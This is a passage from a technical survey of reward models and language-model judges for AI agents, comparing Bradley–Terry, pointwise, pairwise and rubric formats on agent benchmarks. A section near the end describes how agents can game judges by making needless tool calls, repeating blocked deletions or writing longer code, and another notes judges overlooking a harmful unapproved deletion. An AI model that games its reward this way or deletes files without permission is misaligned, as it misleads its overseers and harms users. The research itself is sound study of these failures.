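Expected agreement with people is largest when q is 1, so a judge that maximizes it always chooses asking. The Bradley–Terry likelihood is instead largest when q is 0.67. A judge trained only to agree with people therefore learns which option the majority prefers, but not how large that majority is. Its training favors the same answer whether 55% or 95% of people prefer that option.

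For ranking, that can be an advantage. With 100 votes on each pair in the 55–95 example, the order asking, listing, deleting agrees with 55 + 55 + 95 = 205 votes. The Bradley–Terry order puts listing first and agrees with only 195. A pointwise judge that earned the highest possible reward would therefore rank asking first, even though it gives each step a single score, like a scalar model. It would rank asking first under any schedule that included all three pairs, because no order can agree with more votes than one that matches the majority on every pair. When the majorities form a cycle, no order matches them all, and the schedule again determines which order earns the most reward.

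Feng and colleagues found this kind of training unstable and often worse than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Their alternative keeps the Bradley–Terry likelihood and treats the written reasoning as a hidden step inside it. After writing its thoughts about an option, the model answers a question such as "Is this response good?" Let p be the probability of "Yes", averaged over many possible trains of thought. Then

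P(a preferred to b) = p_a / (p_a + p_b)

If p is 0.8 for asking and 0.2 for deleting, the model predicts that 80% of people prefer asking. The averaged probability is the option's strength, so every Bradley–Terry assumption remains. As in Elo's update, a pair counts for more when the model gave a high probability to the wrong result, whereas the simpler rewards weight every pair equally. The method did better than the simpler rewards on tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, instruction following, and mathematics.

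Rewarding only the verdict also leaves the reasoning unchecked. A judge choosing between two options can be right half the time by guessing, which rarely works for the answer to a maths problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with human critiques of the same pairs. Even when the verdict was correct, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small open model. Some critiques contained errors, and others focused on a trivial point and missed the main one. When the researchers added a bonus for correct verdicts whose critiques matched the human ones, the verdicts became more accurate too.

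A sensible verdict on an agent's step therefore doesn't prove that the danger affected the judge's choice. A judge may choose asking over deleting because the question is polite, then choose a deletion the next time because it is politely worded.

### Training a one-at-a-time judge from pairs

Pointwise judges take little compute to run, but training one directly requires people to score single steps, which they do inconsistently. Song and colleagues' Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling (IRPM) trains a pointwise judge from pairwise votes instead. For each pair, the judge scores the chosen and rejected options separately, four times each. In the best-performing version, an assessment of the chosen option earns a reward of +1 if its score is above the rejected option's average, and −1 otherwise. An assessment of the rejected option earns +1 if its score is below the chosen option's average.

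| Option | Scores in four runs | Average | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask (chosen) | 8, 7, 9, 6 | 7.5 | +1, +1, +1, −1 |
| Delete (rejected) | 5, 7, 8, 4 | 6 | +1, +1, −1, +1 |

When people had marked an option "much better", the gap also had to exceed one point. Dropping pairs with only a slight preference improved accuracy by about 2 percentage points and left roughly 21,000 pairs.

The method is derived from the Bradley–Terry model by replacing each fixed score with a random one and averaging the predicted preference over the possible scores. But the version that used this average directly as the reward collapsed in training, because the judge kept widening the gaps between scores after it had the order right. The successful version mostly rewards the judge for getting the order right. A 2-point gap between asking and deleting therefore doesn't translate into a preference rate, unlike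 a gap between Bradley–Terry scores.

Each comparison takes place within one prompt, so the votes still don't set a common zero for scores from different histories. Written instructions about what a score of 7 means may help, but a developer who wants to add up scores along a run still lacks that common zero.

Song and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model from the same underlying language model and data. Averaged over two benchmarks, accuracy was 71.6% for Bradley–Terry, 77.1% for IRPM and 77.7% for a pairwise judge. In reinforcement learning with eight candidates per prompt, IRPM needed 8 calls, while a pairwise system that compared each candidate with four others needed 32. The scalar Bradley–Terry model was still the fastest.

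Pointwise judges also produce ties, since they tend to give a few round scores. IRPM gave both options the same score in 8.2% of test comparisons. Averaging two runs reduced ties to 2.3%, and averaging eight runs reduced them to 0.5%.

The evidence on its critiques is mixed. GPT-5 could infer the scores from the critiques alone, with a correlation of about 0.9, so the critiques usually match the scores. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 also rated 96% of the critiques as factually correct, but they had no human critiques to compare against, and Wang and colleagues found this way of judging unreliable. In their check on 49 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 73% of critiques on its own and 92% when it could compare their main points with those of a human critique.

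### Adding up criteria, and when to use a veto

A rubric-based reward model works in three stages. Someone writes the criteria, a judge checks the step against each one, and a formula combines the results. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, use the common weighted average

score = Σ w_k z_k / Σ w_k

where z_k is 1 if the step meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and w_k is the weight of that criterion. A rubric for the full disk might look like this:

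| Criterion | Weight | Ask | List | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frees space immediately | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs no reply from the user | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Deals with the old folder | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves every file recoverable | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0.7** |

Deleting the folder wins because its speed and convenience outweigh the permanent loss of files. Raising the last weight from 3 to 6 makes asking and listing tie for first at 0.62, ahead of deleting at 0.54. But then adding another speed criterion with a weight of 2 puts deleting back in the lead, 0.60 to 0.53.

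A veto rule avoids this by rejecting any step that permanently deletes files without permission, whatever its other merits, and using the weighted average only to rank the rest. The rule has to include "without permission" because otherwise it would block deletions the user had agreed to. For a single choice, a weight larger than all the others combined has the same effect as a veto, but in training that adds up scores over a run, several good steps can still make up for one forbidden deletion. A veto also depends on one answer being right, so where possible it's safer to check the command with ordinary code than with a language model.

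Huang and colleagues point out that reward models that combine scores for several qualities in a weighted average still assume transitivity, because the average is a single scale. If the judge scores each step alone against a fixed rubric, IIA holds as well. The rubric's advantage is that the trade-off between speed and safety is written down, so a developer can see and change it.

*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids fixed weights by training the language model on whichever criterion it currently does worst on for each prompt. An agent that always deleted would do well on speed and badly on recoverability, so training would concentrate on recoverability. This protects neglected criteria, but it gives a trivial criterion as much influence over training as an important one.

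Yes/no criteria produce many ties, such as the one between asking and listing above. Four equally weighted criteria allow only five scores. If two steps each had an independent 50% chance of meeting each criterion, they would tie 27% of the time. Jiang and colleagues found similar rates, with ties in 140 of 488 comparisons (29%) on one benchmark and 115 of 444 (26%) on another.

Replacing z_k with the judge's probability of answering "true" minus its probability of answering "false" breaks ties. On the first benchmark, this settled 98 of the 140 ties correctly, compared with 63 for random numbers. On the second, it settled 68 of 115 correctly, compared with 67 for random numbers. The probabilities rarely overturned correct verdicts, but they clearly helped break ties on only one benchmark. They measure how sure the judge is that a step meets a criterion, which may have little to do with how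 much people care about that criterion.

### Rubrics that learn from the same votes

Rubrics often still depend on pairwise voting, because developers use votes to train the models that write and apply them. In Jiang and colleagues' system, one language model writes the rubric and another, the judge, uses it to score the options. After a short supervised stage, training alternates between the two. It rewards the judge for scoring the human-preferred option higher, and the writer for producing a rubric that leads the judge to do so. A penalty discourages long or repetitive rubrics.

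*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) derives rubrics from the differences between the chosen and rejected options. A language model assesses each option on the qualities relevant to the request, quotes evidence for each assessment, and turns the differences into a short rubric. The researchers keep a rubric only if a judge using it picks the same option as the human voter. About 3,000 examples were enough to train the model that writes the rubrics.

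In one case, a judge without a rubric preferred a long, heavily formatted summary that broke off mid-sentence. The generated rubric included a "hard rule" that the summary must be complete, and with it the judge chose the short, complete one. This rule resembles a veto, but the language model still determines the rule's weight.

Keeping only rubrics that agree with the votes also keeps the voters' mistakes. Suppose most people preferred a clean-up script because they didn't notice that it deletes a configuration file. A rubric that penalised the deletion would favour the other script, so the filter would discard it.

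The problem of near-duplicates also arises among rubric criteria. A rubric that includes both "frees space quickly" and "resolves the warning soon" counts speed twice. Liu and colleagues found a lot of redundancy in earlier rubrics, most of which had at least seven items. Removing a few items at random and retraining changed accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points.

A developer can also learn the weights from votes, which again means fitting a Bradley–Terry model. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) scored long answers on nine qualities and fitted a logistic regression to the differences between the two answers' scores in each pair. This is a Bradley–Terry model in which an answer's overall score is a weighted sum of its nine quality scores. It predicted 68% of human choices, about the same as three language-model judges, the best of which reached 69%. Coherence and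 completeness had the largest positive weights. Relevance had a negative weight, probably because it overlaps with other qualities, so a learned weight isn't a reliable measure of what people value.

### Cycles in language-model judges

Pairwise judges can represent cycles in people's preferences, but they also introduce cycles that those preferences don't contain. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two judges compare answers from sets of three language models, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive for 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality and 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were non-transitive for 21% to 23% regardless of how similar the models were, close to the 25% expected from random verdicts. The order of the answers affected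 at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts on over 96% of instructions.

Jahan and colleagues found cycles in 4.7% of testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These are older models, and current ones may do better. According to *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), research has found that cycles are common, vary between models and tasks, and get worse with weaker judges.

Better prompts help only a little. In Xu and colleagues' tests, giving the judge a checklist slightly reduced cycles. Asking it to reason step by step made it less sensitive to the order of the options but produced more cycles, and so did allowing ties. Zhang and colleagues found fewer cycles when a judge considered each checklist item separately than when it gave one overall verdict, but cycles remained even on single items.

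Combining criteria can create a cycle even when each criterion gives a clear ranking. In the earlier disk-space cycle, one group of people ranked the steps by speed, another by safety and a third by thoroughness. A single judge will reproduce that cycle if it ranks the steps on all three criteria and, for each pair, picks the step that wins on more of them. Writing a new rubric for each pair can also create a cycle, because one comparison may emphasise safety and the next speed.

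Cycles on individual instructions mostly averaged out when Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models, and they found none in the overall win rates. The rankings still depended on which model was the fixed baseline. Only 20% of models kept the same position whichever of the 20 was used.

Comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model gave a ranking that agreed more closely with human votes than the ranking from the standard benchmark, which compares each model with one baseline. The Kendall correlation with the human ranking rose from 82.1% to 86.3%, which means 4 more of the 190 pairs of models were in the same order. The Spearman correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. The improvement comes mainly from the round-robin schedule, since with equal numbers of comparisons the Bradley–Terry order is the same as the order by average win rate. The result still shows that a scalar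 model can usefully summarise a judge's verdicts even when some of them contradict each other.

### Several orderings inside one model

Some of these cycles may have a coherent explanation. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. They repeated each comparison with four wordings and in both orders. In nearly every case, the verdicts violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than any single ranking with independent noise could explain. The violations remained with the wording and order held fixed.

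They then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models:

P(i preferred to j) = Σ π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(s_ik − s_jk)]

The judge uses ordering k with probability π_k. It then picks at random with probability α_k, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry scores for that ordering. If a judge ranked steps by speed in some runs and by safety in others, this model could recover both rankings, whereas fitting a single ordering would blend them.

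The number of orderings ranged from one to nearly five. Gemma 4 31B needed one for the car dilemmas and about three for jokes. When the researchers hid all the verdicts on some pairs, the mixture usually predicted the hidden verdicts at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. The largest gains were on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

An ordering need not represent a set of values. In the city task, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two orderings and 41st in the main one. Its true rank is 19th. Chawla and colleagues interpret such results as consistent confusion about particular facts. They acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the orderings and that noise shared between items could look similar. They compared the mixture only with single-ranking models, so the results show that one ranking is not enough, but not that several rankings explain the cycles better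 than a model built for cycles.

The developer's remedy is much the same as when groups of people disagree. Asking the judge about speed and safety separately may reveal two stable rankings, which someone must then decide how to combine.

### What happens to each assumption

Hidden context is the hardest problem for all of these models. A generative judge may have learned from its general training that a command bypasses the recycle bin, but it has no information about whether this user has a backup unless the history mentions one. If 90% of votes favour deleting because the voters knew the folder was usually harmless, a judge trained to match those votes will favour deleting too. A rubric can at least include a check for whether the agent has confirmed that a backup exists. If the history doesn't mention one, the check fails, which is a reason for the agent to ask the user before deleting.

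| Bradley–Terry assumption | Pointwise judge | Pairwise judge | Listwise judge | Weighted rubric, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single scale | Keeps it | Drops it, until verdicts become rewards | Keeps it within one menu | Keeps it, but moves the trade-offs into visible weights |
| Transitivity | Keeps it if scores are averaged over many runs | Drops it | Keeps it within one menu | Keeps it if the judge's answers are stable |
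| Additivity | Drops it, unless trained with the Bradley–Terry likelihood | Drops it | Drops it | Drops it, unless the weights come from a logistic regression on votes |
| IIA | Keeps it | Drops it if rewards are win rates within a menu | Drops it | Keeps it if the rubric is fixed |
| Only recorded inputs affect the choice | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Moves part of it into criteria about missing facts |

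## Weighing the evidence on agent steps and trajectories

Good scores on text answers are a poor guide to how well a reward model judges agents. The scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2 averages 83.2% on three benchmarks of text answers, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues report in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026). The same model scores 66.5% on Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of agent trajectories. INF-ORM, a larger scalar model, scores lower than Skywork-Reward-V2 on the text benchmarks (79.7%) but higher on the agent trajectories (69.2%).

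A developer choosing a reward model for an agent therefore needs evidence from agents. The most useful tests date from 2026. Their labels mean different things because some come from language models, some from reference solutions and some from people.

### Judging whole trajectories

*Aligning Agents via Planning* introduced Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of trajectories, in April 2026. Both trajectories in a pair respond to the same request with the same tools. Some requests are harmful, and the agent should refuse them. Others need a long plan, involve recovering from an error, or come with tools that don't help. Most of the trajectories are real attempts by several language models. The researchers altered the rest to include a mistake, such as a plan that ignores a change to the user's budget.

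A panel of language models supplied the labels. It gave each run three scores from 1 to 5 against a written rubric, and the researchers took the median. They paired a high-scoring run with a lower-scoring one, had a judge compare the two directly, and kept the pair only if that judge agreed with the scores. Two people also judged 291 of the pairs. They agreed well with each other, but the published figure doesn't measure how often they agreed with the panel.

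The best language-model judge, Qwen-Plus, chose the labelled winner 69.96% of the time, averaged over seven categories. The best scalar model, INF-ORM, reached 69.21%, and RRM-32B, the best of three generative models trained specially for judging, reached 66.45%. Each average has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so Qwen-Plus's 0.75-point lead over INF-ORM is too small to show which model is better. Qwen-Plus had also produced some of the runs in the benchmark, which may have affected its choices.

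Scores varied far more among models of the same format than between the best models of each format. INF-ORM has 70 billion parameters, but a scalar model with 7 billion scored 67.0% and a judge with 4 billion scored 67.4%. A scalar model with 27 billion scored 52.8%, and a small Llama judge scored 50.7%, barely better than guessing. Most of these judges are no longer current, and newer ones may do better.

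A few points of accuracy can still matter when a reward model picks among an agent's attempts. In one experiment, an agent made four attempts at each task in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of tool use, and each reward model picked one attempt. Random picks scored 49.3, and perfect picks would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus scored 55.1, about halfway between the two. RRM-32B and Skywork-Reward-V2, which are level on Plan-RewardBench, scored 52.4 and 52.1. INF-ORM wasn't tested, so it's unclear whether a scalar model that matches Qwen-Plus on Plan-RewardBench would also match it on this task.

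### Refusals and very long runs

The averages hide large differences between models on harmful requests. GPT-5 picked the better run 84.8% of the time, Qwen-Plus 55.9%, and another judge, Qwen3-30B, only 40.7%. All six scalar models scored between 49% and 59%. The category has only 51 pairs, so random guessing has a standard error of about 7 points, and none of the scalar models was clearly better than chance. But on hard planning tasks with several user turns, GPT-5 got only 45.8%, while INF-ORM got 65.0%. A developer who chose either model for its stronger category would get poor judgments in the other.

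Length may partly explain the poor results on refusals. The rejected runs in that category were nearly twice as long as the preferred ones on average, so a model that favours long answers would do badly.

The researchers also found that some judges preferred an agent that refused because it lacked the right tool to one that refused because the request was harmful. Others overlooked a harmful final step when it followed a series of helpful ones. If one agent stops to ask before deleting the old folder, and another lists the files, clears the cache, explains its progress and then deletes the folder without asking, such a judge might prefer the second. A developer who worries about unapproved deletions should measure accuracy on such pairs separately, even if average accuracy is high.

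When the input exceeded 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), pairwise judges' accuracy fell sharply, in several cases to below 50%. Scalar models' accuracy declined more gradually. The researchers suspect that pairwise judges did worse because they had to process both runs at once, which doubles the text.

However, few pairs can be that long. The longest single run in the benchmark has about 29,600 tokens, and even in the category with the longest runs, an average pair has about 13,000. The result also reverses when length is measured in turns instead of tokens. In runs of more than 30 turns, judges averaged 65.8% and scalar models 52.0%, the widest gap at any length. Both findings can be true, since many short turns may contain less text than a few long tool outputs. If an agent's logs are long, it is worth testing a judge on both shortened and full logs.

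### Correct steps and wanted steps

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests judgments of single steps. Each of its 984 items has a history, a correct next action and a plausible but wrong one. For some tasks, a language model followed a reference solution up to a certain point and then proposed its own next action. If that action differed in substance from the reference, it became the wrong option. For other tasks, a model attempted the whole task, and if it failed, another model located the first mistake and wrote a correction. Three language models then checked whether each "correct" action was better than the wrong one. In a sample of 100 checked items, people agreed with the result 96% of the time.

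These labels mark which steps are correct, which isn't always the same as which steps users want. In one item, a user asks the agent to copy files into a backup folder. The tool can copy files only within the current folder, so the agent has to change folders first, whatever the user prefers. But whether the agent should ask before deleting an old folder depends on the user's preference. If the reference solution deletes the folder immediately, asking may count as a mistake even if most users would have wanted the agent to ask.

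The researchers trained three versions of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to choose between the two actions. The first learned to name the right action immediately. The second learned to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning before answering. The third went through reinforcement learning, with the usual reward for naming the right option. The researchers took the training items from two of the benchmark's four sources and used the other two to test how well the training carried over.

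On the two familiar sources, average accuracy rose from 34.0% before training to 62.7%, 70.4% and 78.2% for the three versions. On the two unfamiliar ones, it fell from 64.9% to 51.6% for the first version and 56.0% for the second, but rose to 79.0% for the third. Imitation made the model worse at judging unfamiliar tools.

The third version averaged 78.6% overall, higher than GPT-5's 74.4%. Its lead came entirely from the items based on BFCL, one of the two training sources, where it scored 86.4% and GPT-5 scored 44.1%. On the other three sources, GPT-5 averaged 84.5% and the third version 76.0%. GPT-5's score on the BFCL items is odd because it had helped to check their labels, yet it scored below 50%. These items may follow a labelling pattern that a model can only learn from examples.

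Li and colleagues do not list a Bradley–Terry model among those they tested, and all three of their trained versions read both actions together. Their results are a reason to prefer reinforcement learning to imitation when training a judge, but they are not evidence for or against a scalar model of agent steps.

### People's choices between finished websites

The October 2026 test in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used people's votes as labels. Visitors to a site called Code Arena described a website they wanted, tried versions built by two unnamed models, and voted for one. The test set has 6,858 of these votes. Because people judged the finished websites, each vote is a comparison of whole trajectories by their results.

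The researchers trained Bradley–Terry reward models on 20,160 earlier votes. A model given only the code of the two websites predicted 68.2% of people's choices. Adding a recording of a computer-use agent trying out each website raised this to 70.2%. The best language-model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, predicted 65.6% from the code, 67.6% with a screenshot and 69.1% with the recordings. Another judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, did no better with the recordings. The paper also reports 69.7% for a reward model given the full code and 70.8% for the best reward model, so the recordings may add closer to one percentage point than two.

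An ordinary Bradley–Terry model therefore predicted people's choices slightly better than a language-model judge did. But the Bradley–Terry model was trained on thousands of votes of the same kind, which the judge never saw. The researchers also picked judges that were cheap to run, and a stronger judge might have done better.

They removed tied votes, websites that failed to build or didn't use the React framework, pairs with nearly identical code, and votes from people who spent less than one minute or more than ten on the websites. They also excluded votes from the European Union, the United Kingdom and a few other European countries, and votes of unknown origin.

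Some of the discarded votes would have helped test the Bradley–Terry assumptions. Without ties and near-identical pairs, the data provide little information about near-duplicates. Because the training votes included no failed builds, the reward model never learned how bad a failure is. When the researchers used it to train a website-building model, they had to add fixed penalties for failures by hand.

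It is also hard to know how good 70% is. If people would split 70–30 on a typical pair, no model could predict more than 70% of single votes. If they would split 90–10, there is a lot of room for improvement. Collecting repeated votes on a few hundred of the pairs would show how people actually split.

### Training on the verdicts

A reward model that predicts people's choices can still be a poor target for training, because training reinforces anything that raises the score. Several researchers have therefore compared reward formats by the quality of the models trained with them.

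Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, trained a chatbot using three to five written criteria per request. The chatbot wrote eight answers to each request, a judge compared every pair of answers on each criterion, and a formula turned the win rates into rewards. The trained chatbot averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 57.9 when the judge scored each answer separately and the formula stayed the same.

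The comparison of pairwise and pointwise scoring is fairly clean, but it has several weaknesses. Pairwise scoring took 112 judge calls per group of answers, compared with 8 for ordinary pointwise methods. The same language model supplied the rewards and graded the benchmarks, so the chatbot may have learned to write answers that particular model scores highly. Almost two thirds of the gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where the judge also compares answers in pairs. The formula measures each answer against the best and worst results in its group, so replacing one answer can change how the others rank.

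Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, ran a similar test with an agent that searches the web, reads pages and writes research reports. After one pass through the training data, the agent scored 46.3 on a benchmark when its rewards came from comparing every pair of reports, and 42.8 with the best pointwise method. After a second pass, the scores were nearly level, at 50.6 with pairwise comparison and 50.7 with the best pointwise method.

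The researchers also tried ten tournament designs, in which winners advance from round to round. After the second pass, the best design scored 55.1 and the worst scored 46.0. The design that led after the first pass, with 52.3, fell to 47.8. The same judge again supplied the rewards and graded the final reports. When results vary this much between similar designs, a difference of a few points is a weak reason to choose one format over another.

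### Bradley–Terry scores from an agent's own verdicts

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the Bradley–Terry model to summarise a judge's verdicts instead of people's votes. Its agents fix software bugs, and automatic tests decide whether each fix works. When all eight attempts at a bug fail, each earns a reward of 0, and the agent learns nothing from them even if some came much closer than others.

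In an October 2026 method, the agent compares its own failed attempts in pairs, with the correct fix available for reference. It picks the better attempt and rates its preference as slight, clear or strong. A Bradley–Terry fit that gives strong preferences more weight turns these judgments into scores. The scores become bonuses or penalties of at most 0.15, so a fix that passes the tests always gets a higher reward than one that fails.

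On 500 real bug reports, this raised the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model from 32.1% to 34.7%, and that of a 32-billion-parameter model, which had less training, from 34.4% to 35.5%. In a shorter run with the smaller model, random bonuses of the same size didn't help. The success rate was 30.9% with random bonuses, 31.0% with no bonuses and 33.2% with the Bradley–Terry bonuses. The method also beat training on test results alone in every setting on two other benchmarks. The gains are small, though, and the reported spread comes from repeating the evaluation, not the training.

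The agent's verdicts were useful but far from reliable. Their agreement with a stronger model's verdicts was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7, where guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1. Agreement declined somewhat late in training.

This method also places few demands on the Bradley–Terry model, because it never compares scores from different bugs or adds them up along a run. For eight attempts, the agent judges 20 of the 28 possible pairs, so the scores depend less on which pairs are chosen than they would with fewer comparisons. The researchers didn't check whether a simple count of wins would have worked just as well. They briefly tried rubrics and rankings of the whole group and saw no clear improvement, but they didn't tune either one, so their results are only weak evidence against those alternatives.

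### How agents can game the verdicts

An agent could easily exploit some of the judges' faults. In Plan-RewardBench, judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls over one that answered directly. They also tended to give credit for retrying a failed command, even when the agent repeated it unchanged. An agent that learns from such verdicts could raise its score by listing the same files again or repeating a deletion that the computer had blocked.

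Giving a reward model different evidence can make it harder to game. Chi and colleagues trained one website-building model with a reward model that was given only code, and another with one that was given only recordings of the websites in use. The second website-building model wrote 35.7% less code, and 11.5% of its websites failed to build, compared with 18.7% for the first. The researchers attribute the extra code to a known tendency of code-only reward models to score longer code higher. Both reward models used the same Bradley–Terry loss, so the difference came from their inputs.

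Written criteria don't prevent gaming either. Yang and colleagues argue that a model first learns to satisfy criteria that are easy or mostly about style. Once all its answers meet them, those criteria no longer separate good answers from bad ones. In their experiment, one method with a single overall score per report fell from 38.6 to 32.1 on the benchmark during the second pass. Either gaming or ordinary instability in training could have caused the drop. To catch gaming early, developers can track the length of runs and the number of tool calls and repeated commands, alongside the learned reward and the share of completed tasks.

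### Separating the format from everything else

Most comparisons between scalar models and judges change several things at once, and reasoning is the easiest of these to overlook. The fast–slow model of Wu and colleagues helps isolate its effect. It reads two answers together and either picks the better one immediately or reasons first. On the three text benchmarks, its immediate picks were right 77.6% of the time and its reasoned picks 84.2%. An immediate pick took about 0.12 seconds and a reasoned one 27 seconds. Reinforcement learning had trained only the reasoned picks, so part of the accuracy gap may come from that extra training.

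A combined version, which reasoned only when the immediate answer was uncertain, scored 84.3% with 22.5% fewer tokens than full reasoning. The saving is modest because the model still reasoned about most pairs. On JudgeBench, the hardest of the three benchmarks, reasoning corrected a wrong immediate answer in 26% of cases but changed a right one to a wrong one in 18%.

Reasoning may help judges less when they evaluate agents. Plan-RewardBench tested two versions of a 235-billion-parameter judge. The version trained to reason at length averaged 68.6%, and the other averaged 69.5%. The reasoning version was better on refusals (78.9% against 65.7%) but worse on hard planning tasks with a single user request (60.1% against 71.4%).

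More training data can make up for a lack of reasoning. Skywork-Reward-V2 generates no reasoning, but it averages 83.2% on the text benchmarks, only about a point below the fast–slow model, which uses the same underlying language model. Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on about 20 million annotations, compared with 20,000 examples for the fast–slow model.

The evidence given to a model can also matter more than the model's size. On votes about games, a 4-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model given code and recordings reached 70.2% accuracy, slightly more than the 69.8% of a 27-billion-parameter model given only code. But the recordings have to be good. When Chi and colleagues replaced them with recordings made by a weaker agent, a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 70.2% to 67.4%, below the 68.6% that a model of that size reached from code alone. In a separate test, letting a judge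 operate the games raised the share of broken features it caught from 63.0% to 71.1%, but hardly changed its accuracy on working ones.

The labels can favour some models over others. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro supplied the labels for Plan-RewardBench, and two related models had top scores, GPT-5 on refusals and Gemini 3 Flash on unhelpful tools. These two may be better judges in those categories, or they may make the same mistakes as the models that supplied the labels.

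| Source | What the researchers compared | Result | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Aligning Agents via Planning* | Best scalar model and best judge | 69.2% and 70.0% | Underlying model, training data, reasoning |
| Chi and colleagues | Bradley–Terry model and best judge, both with recordings | 70.2% and 69.1% | Only the Bradley–Terry model had learned from similar votes |
| Wu and colleagues | Immediate and reasoned answers from one model | 77.6% and 84.2% | Extra training for the reasoned answers |
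| Shen and colleagues | Pointwise and pairwise rubric scores as rewards | 57.9 and 63.0 | Number of calls to the judge |
| Yang and colleagues | Best pointwise and full pairwise rewards, after two passes | 50.7 and 50.6 | Number of calls to the judge, reward formula |

### Why accuracy on pairs cannot test the assumptions

None of these results shows whether the Bradley–Terry assumptions hold for agent steps, because accuracy depends only on which option a model ranks higher. In the earlier example with majorities of 83%, 83% and 63%, the fitted model's predictions were each wrong by about 17 percentage points, but all of them favoured the majority's choice. If a test had equal numbers of votes on the three pairs, the model would predict 77% of the votes correctly, which is the highest accuracy any model could reach.

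Even when the failure changes which step ranks first, it may hardly affect accuracy. In the example where 55% of people preferred asking but the model ranked listing first, the model would predict 65% of votes correctly if each pair had the same number of votes, compared with 68% for a model that ranked the steps correctly. A developer would probably attribute such a small gap to a slightly weaker model. If the test didn't compare asking with listing, there would be no gap.

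Nor can pairs test the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which takes a longer menu.

The benchmarks also leave out the data that could show a scalar model failing. Plan-RewardBench bases its labels on scores on a single scale and drops pairs where a direct comparison disagreed with those scores, so a scalar model could in principle get every pair right. ToolPRMBench's labels, "correct" and "incorrect", also form a single scale, with only two levels. People's votes on websites could contain cycles, but the 6,858 pairs use 13,716 different websites, so no website appears in two comparisons and the data can't reveal a cycle.

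A better test would use saved histories and repeated votes, as the tests for cycles do. A developer could take 30 histories with three candidate steps each, including some near-duplicates. For each history, 100 people would compare each of the three pairs, and another 100 would choose among all three steps. That makes 400 votes per history and 12,000 in total, fewer than Chi and colleagues used to train their reward models.

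The developer would then train four models on a separate set of votes, all starting from the same language model and given the same information. Two would score one step at a time, and two would read both steps together. One model of each kind would reason before answering, and the other would answer immediately. All four would have to predict preference rates, because a judge that only picks a winner can't be tested for additivity.

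If reading both steps together improves the predicted rates mainly in histories where people's log-odds are not additive, then the Bradley–Terry assumption was causing the errors. If it helps equally in all histories, the errors have another cause, perhaps how easily a model detects small differences between two steps. The developer can test IIA by comparing the menu choices with what Luce's rule predicts from the one-step models' scores.

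The developer should also count how many people prefer each model's top-ranked step to each alternative. With only a hundred votes per pair, a 55–45 split could be due to chance, so the developer should give close results little weight. If all four models nearly always pick the same step, the developer can use the cheapest model to choose the agent's next step.
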